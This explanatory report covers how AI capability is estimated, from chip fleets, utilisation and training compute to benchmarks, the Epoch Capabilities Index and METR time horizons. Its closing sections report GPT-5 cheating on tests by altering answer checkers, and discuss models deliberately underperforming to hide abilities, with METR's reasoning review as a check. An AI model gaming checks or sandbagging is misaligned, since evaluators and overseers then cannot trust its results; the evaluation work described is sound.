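An invented example shows how utilisation combines with the other steps between a chip total and a trained model. Fleet A has 500,000 H100s and Fleet B has 150,000. In Fleet A, 70% of the chips are running, and half of those are available to the company's AI lab. The lab uses 20% of its share for one training run, at an MFU of 15%. In Fleet B, all the chips are running and available to the lab, which uses 40% of them for one run, at an MFU of 40%. Both runs last 90 days, or 7.78 million seconds, and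 each H100 has a 16-bit peak of 989 teraFLOP/s.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | 500,000 | 150,000 |
| Chips running | 350,000 | 150,000 |
| Chips the lab may use | 175,000 | 150,000 |
| Chips in the run | 35,000 | 60,000 |
| Peak speed of those chips (FLOP/s) | 3.5 × 10^19 | 5.9 × 10^19 |
| MFU | 15% | 40% |
| Speed achieved (FLOP/s) | 5.2 × 10^18 | 2.4 × 10^19 |
| Training compute over 90 days (FLOP) | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.8 × 10^26 |

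Lab A's owner has 3.3 times as many chips as lab B's owner, but lab A itself has only 17% more to work with than lab B. Even so, lab B's training run is 4.6 times as large as lab A's, which is about the size of the run that produced Llama 3 405B in 2024.

MFU is the largest single cause of the reversal, but even if A's engineers raised theirs from 15% to 40%, their run would reach only 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, 58% of B's. At 15%, A could match B only by putting 160,000 of its 175,000 chips into the run, which would leave very few for experiments or customers.

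A's numbers are plausible. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of 2025, Meta had 74% of its chips running and 52% of those were going to its AI lab, and A's MFU is only slightly below Nvidia's average. B's numbers are more optimistic, because no real fleet has every chip running and few labs sustain 40% for three months. If B's 40% applied only while the run was going smoothly, and B lost as much time as Beam did, its total would fall to 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That is still 3.5 times A's total, with nothing deducted from A's for failures.

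## How much of the difference between models does training compute explain?

Training compute explains most of the difference between models trained with very different amounts of it, but much less of the difference between close rivals. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026), the largest study of the question, compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute, but only about a third of the variation across all models. The 80–90% figure depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute that is almost certainly much too high.

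### The case for compute

Mertens and colleagues took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and fitted one equation to all of them:

ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log10(training compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer, corrected for lucky guesses. The period term captures progress that all developers share, and the developer term captures any lasting advantage of one company. The remainder is specific to a single model. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%. The table converts the other effects in the same way.

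| Difference between two models | Worth how much compute? | A score of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the training compute | 2× | 56% |
| Ten times the training compute | 10× | 69% |
| A hundred times the training compute | 100× | 83% |
| Shared progress from the first period (to September 2023) to the last (from July 2024) | 7.5× | 67% |
| 90th instead of 10th percentile for efficiency, same developer and period | 41× | 78% |
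| Most efficient major developer instead of a typical small one | about 61× | 80% |

Differences in efficiency can therefore matter as much as a very large difference in compute. Compute still matters most at the frontier in this study because developers increased it so much. By the study's figures, GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, took about 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay in the lead without better access to compute than its rivals.

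A correlation between compute and capability across companies could mislead, since labs with more compute may also have better researchers. Comparing models from one family avoids this problem, because the developer used the same methods and data for all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) makes this comparison for three generations of Llama models, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Ten times as much compute added about 0.39 points on average. The best models available were improving by about 0.55 points a year, so a tenfold increase in compute matched roughly eight months of progress.

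The long-run trend also fits. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that training compute and the length of the tasks models can complete both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. This is weaker evidence than the Llama comparison, because methods and data also improved over those years.

### Where the 80–90% comes from

The frontier figure comes from only two models. Mertens and colleagues split each model's predicted log-odds into parts and attributed 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. OpenAI has never published GPT-4.5's training compute, so they used an estimate of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP from the website LifeArchitect.ai.

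OpenAI didn't have enough chips for a training run of 4 × 10^27 FLOP. At a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 30%, the run would need about 940,000 H100s for 165 days, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI could use the equivalent of only 384,000 at the end of 2024. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts GPT-4.5's training compute at just 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, with low confidence. The chips and training time that Epoch AI assumed when estimating the run's cost imply about 2 × 10^26 FLOP at the same MFU.

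The log-odds of a correct answer rose by about 2.5 between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. How much of that compute explains depends on which estimate is right:

| GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) | Contribution of compute to the log-odds | Share of the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 (Mertens and colleagues) | +2.9 | more than all of it |
| 2 × 10^26 (from chips and days) | +1.9 | about 75% |
| 6.4 × 10^25 (Epoch AI's list) | +1.5 | about 60% |

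These shares use the study's value of 0.79 per tenfold increase, which refitting the equation might change slightly. Compute is the largest single factor in every row, but methods could explain much more of the difference if compute's share is 60–75% than if it is 80–90%.

Mertens and colleagues checked their result by excluding all models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek's V3 then had the top score, and compute still appeared to be the main cause of progress. But they put V3's compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches the 6N rule applied to all 671 billion of its weights and its 14.8 trillion training tokens. Only 37 billion of those weights are active, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. With that figure, compute explains only about a quarter of the rise from Llama 2 70B to V3. The same mistake may explain the study's surprising ranking of DeepSeek as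 the least efficient of the ten major developers.

### Why compute explains only a third of the variation overall

Across all 809 models, compute accounts for 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% is unexplained. Some of the unexplained variation comes from how the sample was built. Most of the models are modified versions of about 211 base models, and Mertens and colleagues generally gave each version the compute of its base, so compute can't explain any of the difference between models with the same recorded figure. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute accounts for 45% of the variation.

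The percentage of variation that compute explains also depends on which models are in the sample. In this sample, a model at the 95th percentile was trained with 1,321 times as much compute as a model at the 5th. If every model had been trained with the same amount, compute would explain none of the variation, even though adding more would help just as much.

A more useful measure for comparing two labs is how often the model with more compute scores higher. If the remainders follow a normal distribution with the 41-fold spread in the first table, then of two models from the same developer and period, the one with twice as much training compute would still score lower about 37% of the time. With ten times as much compute, it would score lower about 13% of the time, and with a hundred times, about 1%. The true percentages are probably lower, because the 41-fold spread also includes errors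 in the compute estimates.

Extra compute also seems to raise scores less among larger models. For the larger half of the major developers' models, ten times as much compute adds 0.47 to the log-odds instead of 0.79, so a score of 50% would rise to only 61%. However, that half includes most of the closed models whose compute was guessed, and errors in those guesses would usually make the effect of compute look smaller than it is.

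The results for a second benchmark, MATH Level 5, are similar, except that efficiency varies 186-fold within a developer, which suggests that some developers had trained specifically for mathematics. The study excludes reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, because their inference compute was unknown. When the ten reasoning models in the data are included, compute explains less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor. Nearly all the leading models since then have been reasoning models, so the study's main results describe an earlier period.

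The equation does not include the number of chips a company owns. Owning more chips changes the prediction for the company's next model only if the company uses the extra chips to train it.

### How GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less training compute

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Ho and colleagues still give GPT-5 a higher index score, 2.65 on its "high" reasoning setting against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. At the rate they measured in the Llama families, gaining those 0.56 points with unchanged methods would have required about 28 times as much compute. The rate differs among the three families, so the figure could be anywhere from 16 to about 100 times.

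Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI having found a much cheaper way to improve its models. Until 2024, most developers spent about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Then researchers developed the reinforcement learning techniques behind reasoning models, and tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If pre-training costs $200 million and post-training costs $2 million, tripling pre-training costs another $400 million, while tripling post-training costs only another $4 million. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the new techniques let developers cut pre-training compute tenfold without losing performance. In its example, developers could match a model that cost $202 million to train for $22 million.

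OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to GPT-4.5 or another model that large. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a bigger model requires more experiments and more high-quality tasks, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, scores on the index rose from 1.77 (GPT-4o) to 2.28 (o1), 2.51 (o3) and 2.65 (GPT-5) without a new round of pre-training. At the Llama rate, a rise that large would take nearly 200 times as much pre-training compute. Some of the rise came from inference, though, since reasoning models use far more compute on each question than GPT-4o did.

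*METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that progress on tests of how long a task models can complete sped up in 2024 and 2025, although compute grew no faster than before. It takes this as a sign that capability depends less on compute than people had believed.

GPT-5 is weaker evidence against the importance of compute in general. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller. The saving in the final run was also temporary. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers could scale up reasoning training about tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pre-training compute, it would use as much compute as pre-training after eight months, and further increases would then be expensive. Epoch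 AI therefore expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5.

### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek released R1, its first major reasoning model, in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI introduced o1. R1 came close to o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts o1's training compute at 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times R1's 4 × 10^24.

R1's figure is fairly solid because DeepSeek published the details of V3, the model R1 was built on. The o1 figure, which Epoch AI calls speculative, assumes that o1 was GPT-4o with a little extra training. Epoch AI had estimated GPT-4o's compute from its benchmark scores, based on how much compute other models with similar scores had used. When Epoch AI tried this method on models with known compute, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It overestimated the compute for DeepSeek's V2 by a factor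 of 4.6, probably because V2 was unusually efficient. If GPT-4o was just as efficient, o1 took only about twice as much compute as R1.

Comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B is safer, since both developers published the inputs. V3 had the top score in the version of Mertens and colleagues' study that excludes the LifeArchitect.ai estimates, and its training used less than a tenth of the Llama model's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Much of the reduction came from V3's sparse design. The five months between the two releases also helped, but at the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimate, that accounts for only a factor of about two. So DeepSeek trained far more efficiently than Meta had, but it is much harder to tell whether it trained more efficiently than OpenAI.

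### Can a lab make up for a tenth of the compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. A lab so far behind can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Epoch AI argues that these approaches close the gap only if they help the poorer lab more than the richer one. If both labs become three times as efficient, the richer one still has ten times as much effective compute.

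Scarcity pushes poorer labs to look for savings. DeepSeek devised a more compact way to store the information a model needs about earlier text, and a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs less compute. When a risky idea fails, it also costs less if the training run was small. But richer labs can run more experiments and pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as DeepSeek's, after adjusting for the cost of living. The Transformer (the design behind nearly all current language models), scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. Epoch AI therefore expects richer labs to innovate faster. That seems right on average, though DeepSeek shows that a poorer lab can beat a richer one.

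Copying a method is quicker than inventing one, especially once a rival has shown that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a lab that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would be improving meanwhile. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not freed them from doing their own research.

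Leading labs can also copy, and copying is easier when a poorer rival publishes its model's weights. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

Epoch AI considers distillation from rivals' models the most promising way for a poorer lab to catch up. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough to give a student model much of R1's reasoning ability, whereas pre-training uses trillions of tokens.

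DeepSeek showed this by training several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs. AIME and MATH test competition mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
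| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation appears to save depends heavily on the test. The 7B student keeps 95% of its teacher's score on MATH but only 70% on the harder AIME. Epoch AI estimates that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold, and for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more. It guesses that the saving across a broad range of abilities is several-fold. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training.

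Labs use rivals' models in this way on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that Chinese developers were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026).

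Anthropic argues that Chinese labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on such extraction, a claim that also supports its campaign for export controls on chips. The claim is plausible for MiniMax, which Epoch AI thinks may have obtained around 100 billion tokens. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, they would total only about 1.2 billion tokens, less than a third of what it takes to distil R1. DeepSeek also used some of them to have Claude grade other answers, which can be valuable in small quantities. Still, the Claude exchanges that Anthropic detected probably explain little of DeepSeek's efficiency.

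Distillation has other limits. Student models may do well on tests that resemble their training data and worse on others. OpenAI's "mini" models, for instance, tend to be weak at recalling facts. A leading lab can also limit distillation by keeping its best model private or selling it only to selected customers. Student models still seem to need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to become good at a wide range of tasks.

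Epoch AI concludes that poorer labs probably can't make up for a tenfold disadvantage in training compute at the frontier, though it doesn't rule this out. Its estimate of how much compute distillation saves is partly guesswork. A lab that cut its compute needs fivefold through distillation and twofold through better methods would make up the difference as long as its richer rivals gained nothing comparable, which is possible for a while but hard to sustain.

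A lab that can't match the frontier may still be close behind it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the same level about 15 months later, even if it copies others no faster than the rest of the field does. Ho and colleagues' own range for the yearly gain runs from nothing to fiftyfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. The delay would be more than three years at twofold and about seven months at fiftyfold.

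### Better data, and methods that need scale

Calculating a delay this way assumes that better methods help small and large training runs equally. Whether they do depends on the method.

Better data seems to explain a large part of the difference between models. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel and Han, in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. The newest data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12 when the design was held fixed, and the newest design reduced it by a factor of 3.7 when the data was held fixed. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 15 over six years, or 1.57 per year. That is much less than 12 × 3.7, or 44, so the two kinds of improvement partly overlap.

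Good public datasets should help labs with little compute. But the experiment used at most 10^19 FLOP per model, less than a hundred-thousandth of what Llama 3.1 405B took. Patel and Han suspect careful filtering matters less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well. They also think better designs helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit their small runs couldn't measure.

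Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found direct evidence that some methods help more at larger scales. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much as the Transformer at a low level of accuracy and 29 times at a higher one. Most of the other improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two each and helped about equally at every size they tried.

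Extending these trends to the large training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements since 2012 add up as follows:

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (better balance of model size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The first two factors grow with training compute, and they account for 88% of the total gain on a log scale. For a run of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be about 20-fold. A developer with little compute therefore gained far less from ten years of published research than one with a lot.

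Epoch AI points out that the study's experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and at less than 10^17 for the LSTMs, while its conclusions concern runs about 100,000 times as large. The study also covers nothing after 2023. Mertens and colleagues looked for a similar effect by checking whether the benefit of compute grew over time in their data. The log-odds gained from ten times as much compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last. Gundlach and colleagues would predict a rise, but this one was well within the margin of error.

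The pattern also may not be inevitable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to large scale because their labs were scaling up, and that researchers limited to a fixed amount of compute might find methods suited to small runs. DeepSeek's savings partly fit that idea, although V3 was a large model by most standards.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, two labs that both use Transformers can be further apart in capability than if they both used LSTMs, because a tenfold advantage in compute improves Transformers more. A small lab would also find it harder to discover the next method like the Transformer. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM looks modest in a small experiment, and a lab that can't afford larger experiments could mistake a method that only helps above a certain size for a failure.

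## How is capability measured from what models do, and when do the measures fail?

The most direct way to learn what a model can do is to give it tasks and check the results. The score already reflects the effects of idle chips, low utilisation, good data and clever training methods. A tester therefore needs only access to the model, whereas an observer who starts from a chip count has to estimate each of those factors separately, and the errors multiply.

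An evaluation is any test of what a model can do, and a benchmark is a fixed, published set of such tests. Evaluations can mislead too, but outsiders can often address this by writing harder questions, keeping them secret, or running the same model again with better tools.

### How many benchmarks become one score

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the test no longer separates them. Testers also rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, so many pairs of models have no test in common. To get around both problems, Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

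One number can stand for many tests only if models that do well on one tend to do well on the others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. These figures are probably a little high, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 at almost anything. Rankings may differ more for models released within a few months of each other.

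The index rests on one equation:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It rises steeply in the middle and flattens at both ends, as test scores do when a test is far too hard or far too easy. Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how sharply the benchmark separates models near that level.

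In the invented example below, three models took two tests, but nobody ran Model A on test Y or Model C on test X. To fix the scale, we set test X's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. We also assume that test Y has a slope of 2, which keeps the arithmetic short.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | not tested | 1.0 |
| B | 88% | 38% | 2.0 |
| C | not tested | 82% | 3.0 |

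A's 73% is σ(1), so its capability is 1. B's 88% is σ(2), so its capability is 2. B also scored 38% on Y, which is σ(−0.5), so 2 × (2 − difficulty) = −0.5 and Y's difficulty is 2.25. C's 82% on Y is σ(1.5), which puts C's capability 0.75 above Y's difficulty, at 3. C is therefore two units more capable than A, although they never took the same test. The equation also predicts that A would score 8% on Y and C would score 95% on X.

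Real scores never fit this neatly, so Ho and colleagues, who developed the method, had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about seven scores per model and less than a fifth of the possible combinations. WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, served as test X. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the fitted equation accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores.

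### Task length in human time

Readers can't tell from an index score what a model can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a paper from METR, proposed a more concrete measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can check the results.

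METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. Skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task. The model then makes several independent attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

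chance of success = σ(slope × (ln horizon − ln task length))

This is almost the index equation, with the logarithm of the horizon as the capability and the logarithm of task length as the difficulty. For a model with a slope of 1 and a horizon of two hours, the predicted chance of success is 50% on a two-hour task, 80% on a 30-minute task and 20% on an eight-hour task. METR also publishes 80% horizons; this model's would be 30 minutes.

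The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, though it is often misread as how long a model can work by itself. When models succeed, they are usually several times faster than a person. Tasks of similar length also vary in difficulty for a model, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, and someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner.

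Ho and colleagues checked their index against METR's results. They fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and used the other models to test it. The R² was 0.85, meaning that the index accounted for 85% of the variation. GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test, managed 0.75 by itself, and the median for single benchmarks was 0.62. The fitted line gives

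time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × capability − 4.58)

GPT-4's capability score of 1.60 converts to a time horizon of about four minutes, which matches the estimate in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). GPT-5's score of 2.65 converts to about three hours, somewhat above METR's figure. The two measures clearly follow the same broad progress. But horizons range from minutes to hours, so even with an R² of 0.85, the measures can easily differ on how two similar models compare.

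Time horizons measure skills that question-and-answer tests miss. A model can pass those tests with one short reply per question, but METR's longer tasks require it to plan, use tools, and notice and fix mistakes. METR's typical example is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish in an hour.

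### Paid projects and real jobs

Much valuable work can't be checked automatically. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on real freelance projects. Judges compare each result with a human professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. By November 2026, the best score was 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

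This test covers the quality of a whole finished product, including faults that a client would notice but a program might miss. Its standard is easy to understand but harsh. Work that falls slightly short of the professional's counts the same as useless work, so a low score can hide a lot of progress. Human judging is also slower than automatic scoring and leaves more room for disagreement.

Models tend to look worse when people judge their work. METR found that performance dropped substantially when it scored results as a whole instead of with automatic checks. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added open-ended tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon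 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes a similar result from Epoch AI, which tested six models on real tasks from its own office work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

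*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) converts index scores into time horizons and gets an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. Naam's central estimates for research work inside OpenAI and Google are only about 12 and 9 minutes, so the horizon from index scores is 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam used the same models for both figures, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

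The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement, and some of the tasks in the companies' data may have been impossible for anyone. The 80% threshold also makes the companies' results sound worse than they are. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But a large gap remains even if Naam's conversion is several times too high. A time horizon measured on tidy, self-contained tasks poorly predicts how long a job a model can do in an office, though it can still show which of two models is better.

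### When the test becomes too easy

A benchmark gives little information about models that score near the top of its range. On test X in the example, raising a model's capability from 0 to 1 adds 23 points to its score, but raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3 points. A few badly written questions can hide a difference that small.

Time horizons have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, could solve some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had few tasks hard enough to show the limit of its ability. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, but Understanding AI pointed out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

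In this range, the choice of curve starts to matter as much as the model's results. METR (2026) edited Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved. The curve has only one slope, so a few failures on very easy tasks flatten all of it, and a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper and the horizon shorter. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

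The obvious remedy is to add harder tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But long tasks are expensive to time. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the others.

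Those estimates are rough. METR calculates that about 80% of them are within a factor of four of the true length, and about 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three. The longest listed times are more likely to be overestimates, which pushes up the horizons of the best models. METR's correction for this would lower those horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

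Errors like these matter less for comparisons between models than for the horizons themselves. If the human times are all too long, every model's horizon is too long, and the order of the models hardly changes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that the time horizons take to double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

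A capability index handles saturation differently. As models get close to the top score on old benchmarks, Epoch AI can add harder ones, because models that took both connect them, as Model B connects tests X and Y. The connection is weakest for the newest benchmarks, on which few models have done well yet. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how difficult these benchmarks are.

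### Leaked questions and training for the test

A model may have seen the test questions during training, since developers collect text from all over the internet. It can then get a high score by remembering answers. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private for this reason. When it tests a model with public weights, it also looks for a hosting company that won't keep a copy of the tasks.

METR can check for leaks by leaving out the tasks it has published. For most models, this changed the 50% horizon by 5–10%, sometimes upwards. For Opus 4.6, the horizon fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks on AI research. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0–50% of its attempts, compared with 86–100% for Opus 4.6.

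This looks suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. The model also does well on other problems that, like RE-Bench, involve making a program faster or more accurate. METR suspects that the drop occurred mainly because a handful of tasks can move the result a lot. That is reasonable, but the comparison can't prove it, and the private tasks give a safer estimate whether or not METR is right.

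Developers can also raise a model's score without seeing the test questions, by training it heavily on similar problems. The model does improve at that type of problem, but its score then overstates how good it is at everything else. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the gap between open and closed models is larger than the index shows.

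Combining many benchmarks helps, because a developer would have to optimise for all of them to get the full benefit, but it doesn't solve the problem. In Ho and colleagues' data the average model had only about seven scores, so one or two inflated results could matter. Some scores come from the developers, who may publish only the flattering ones. Epoch AI therefore also runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which publish results whether they are good or bad.

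A model can even cheat during the test, for example by changing the program that checks its answer instead of solving the problem. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes many cases of cheating by GPT-5. METR now uses AI and keywords to search every set of results for signs of cheating. Several people review the suspicious attempts before METR decides whether to change the score.

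### The same model with a different test setup

A model's score can depend heavily on the test setup, which is the prompts, tools and software around the model during a test. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the organisation ARC Prize, with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. With the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. ARC Prize, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), verified the perfect score.

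The model was the same in both runs, so the extra 30 points came from the setup around it. The setup also determines which model appears to be ahead. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup. That was almost nine points better than OpenAI's Astra with the same setup, but lower than the 100% Astra scored with the other one.

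Both of Astra's scores are useful. A standard setup gives every model the same conditions, so it is fairer for ranking models, though it may suit some better than others. An adapted setup comes closer to what a skilled customer could get out of the model. Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score is a mistake. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their index has some of this problem, because outside testers often used different setups for different models.

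METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a setup for each model, then tests the model on a larger, separate set. Choosing a setup for each model gives every model a fair chance, and using separate tasks prevents METR from tuning the setup to the test. METR also checks whether the model ran out of tokens, since a model that had to stop early may only have needed a larger token budget.

### Models that do worse than they could

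A capable model can fail because of a bad setup, a broken tool or a confusing instruction, so a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that solves a task without cheating can do that task at least some of the time, while a failure may only mean that the tester hasn't found the right way to ask.

A model that underperforms on purpose is harder to deal with. A model could in principle detect that it is being tested and hide an ability, perhaps because a high score would lead to restrictions. Repeating the test wouldn't help, because the model could fail the same way each time.

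Before GPT-5's release, METR checked whether the model was deliberately underperforming on tests by having AI review the reasoning it wrote down while it worked. METR concluded that this was unlikely, and OpenAI's answers to a list of questions made it more confident that the results weren't misleading. But the method works only if the developer gives testers access to the reasoning and the reasoning accurately records how the model reached its answer. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work, so its conclusion about GPT-5 is no reassurance about later models.

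### Different strengths behind one score

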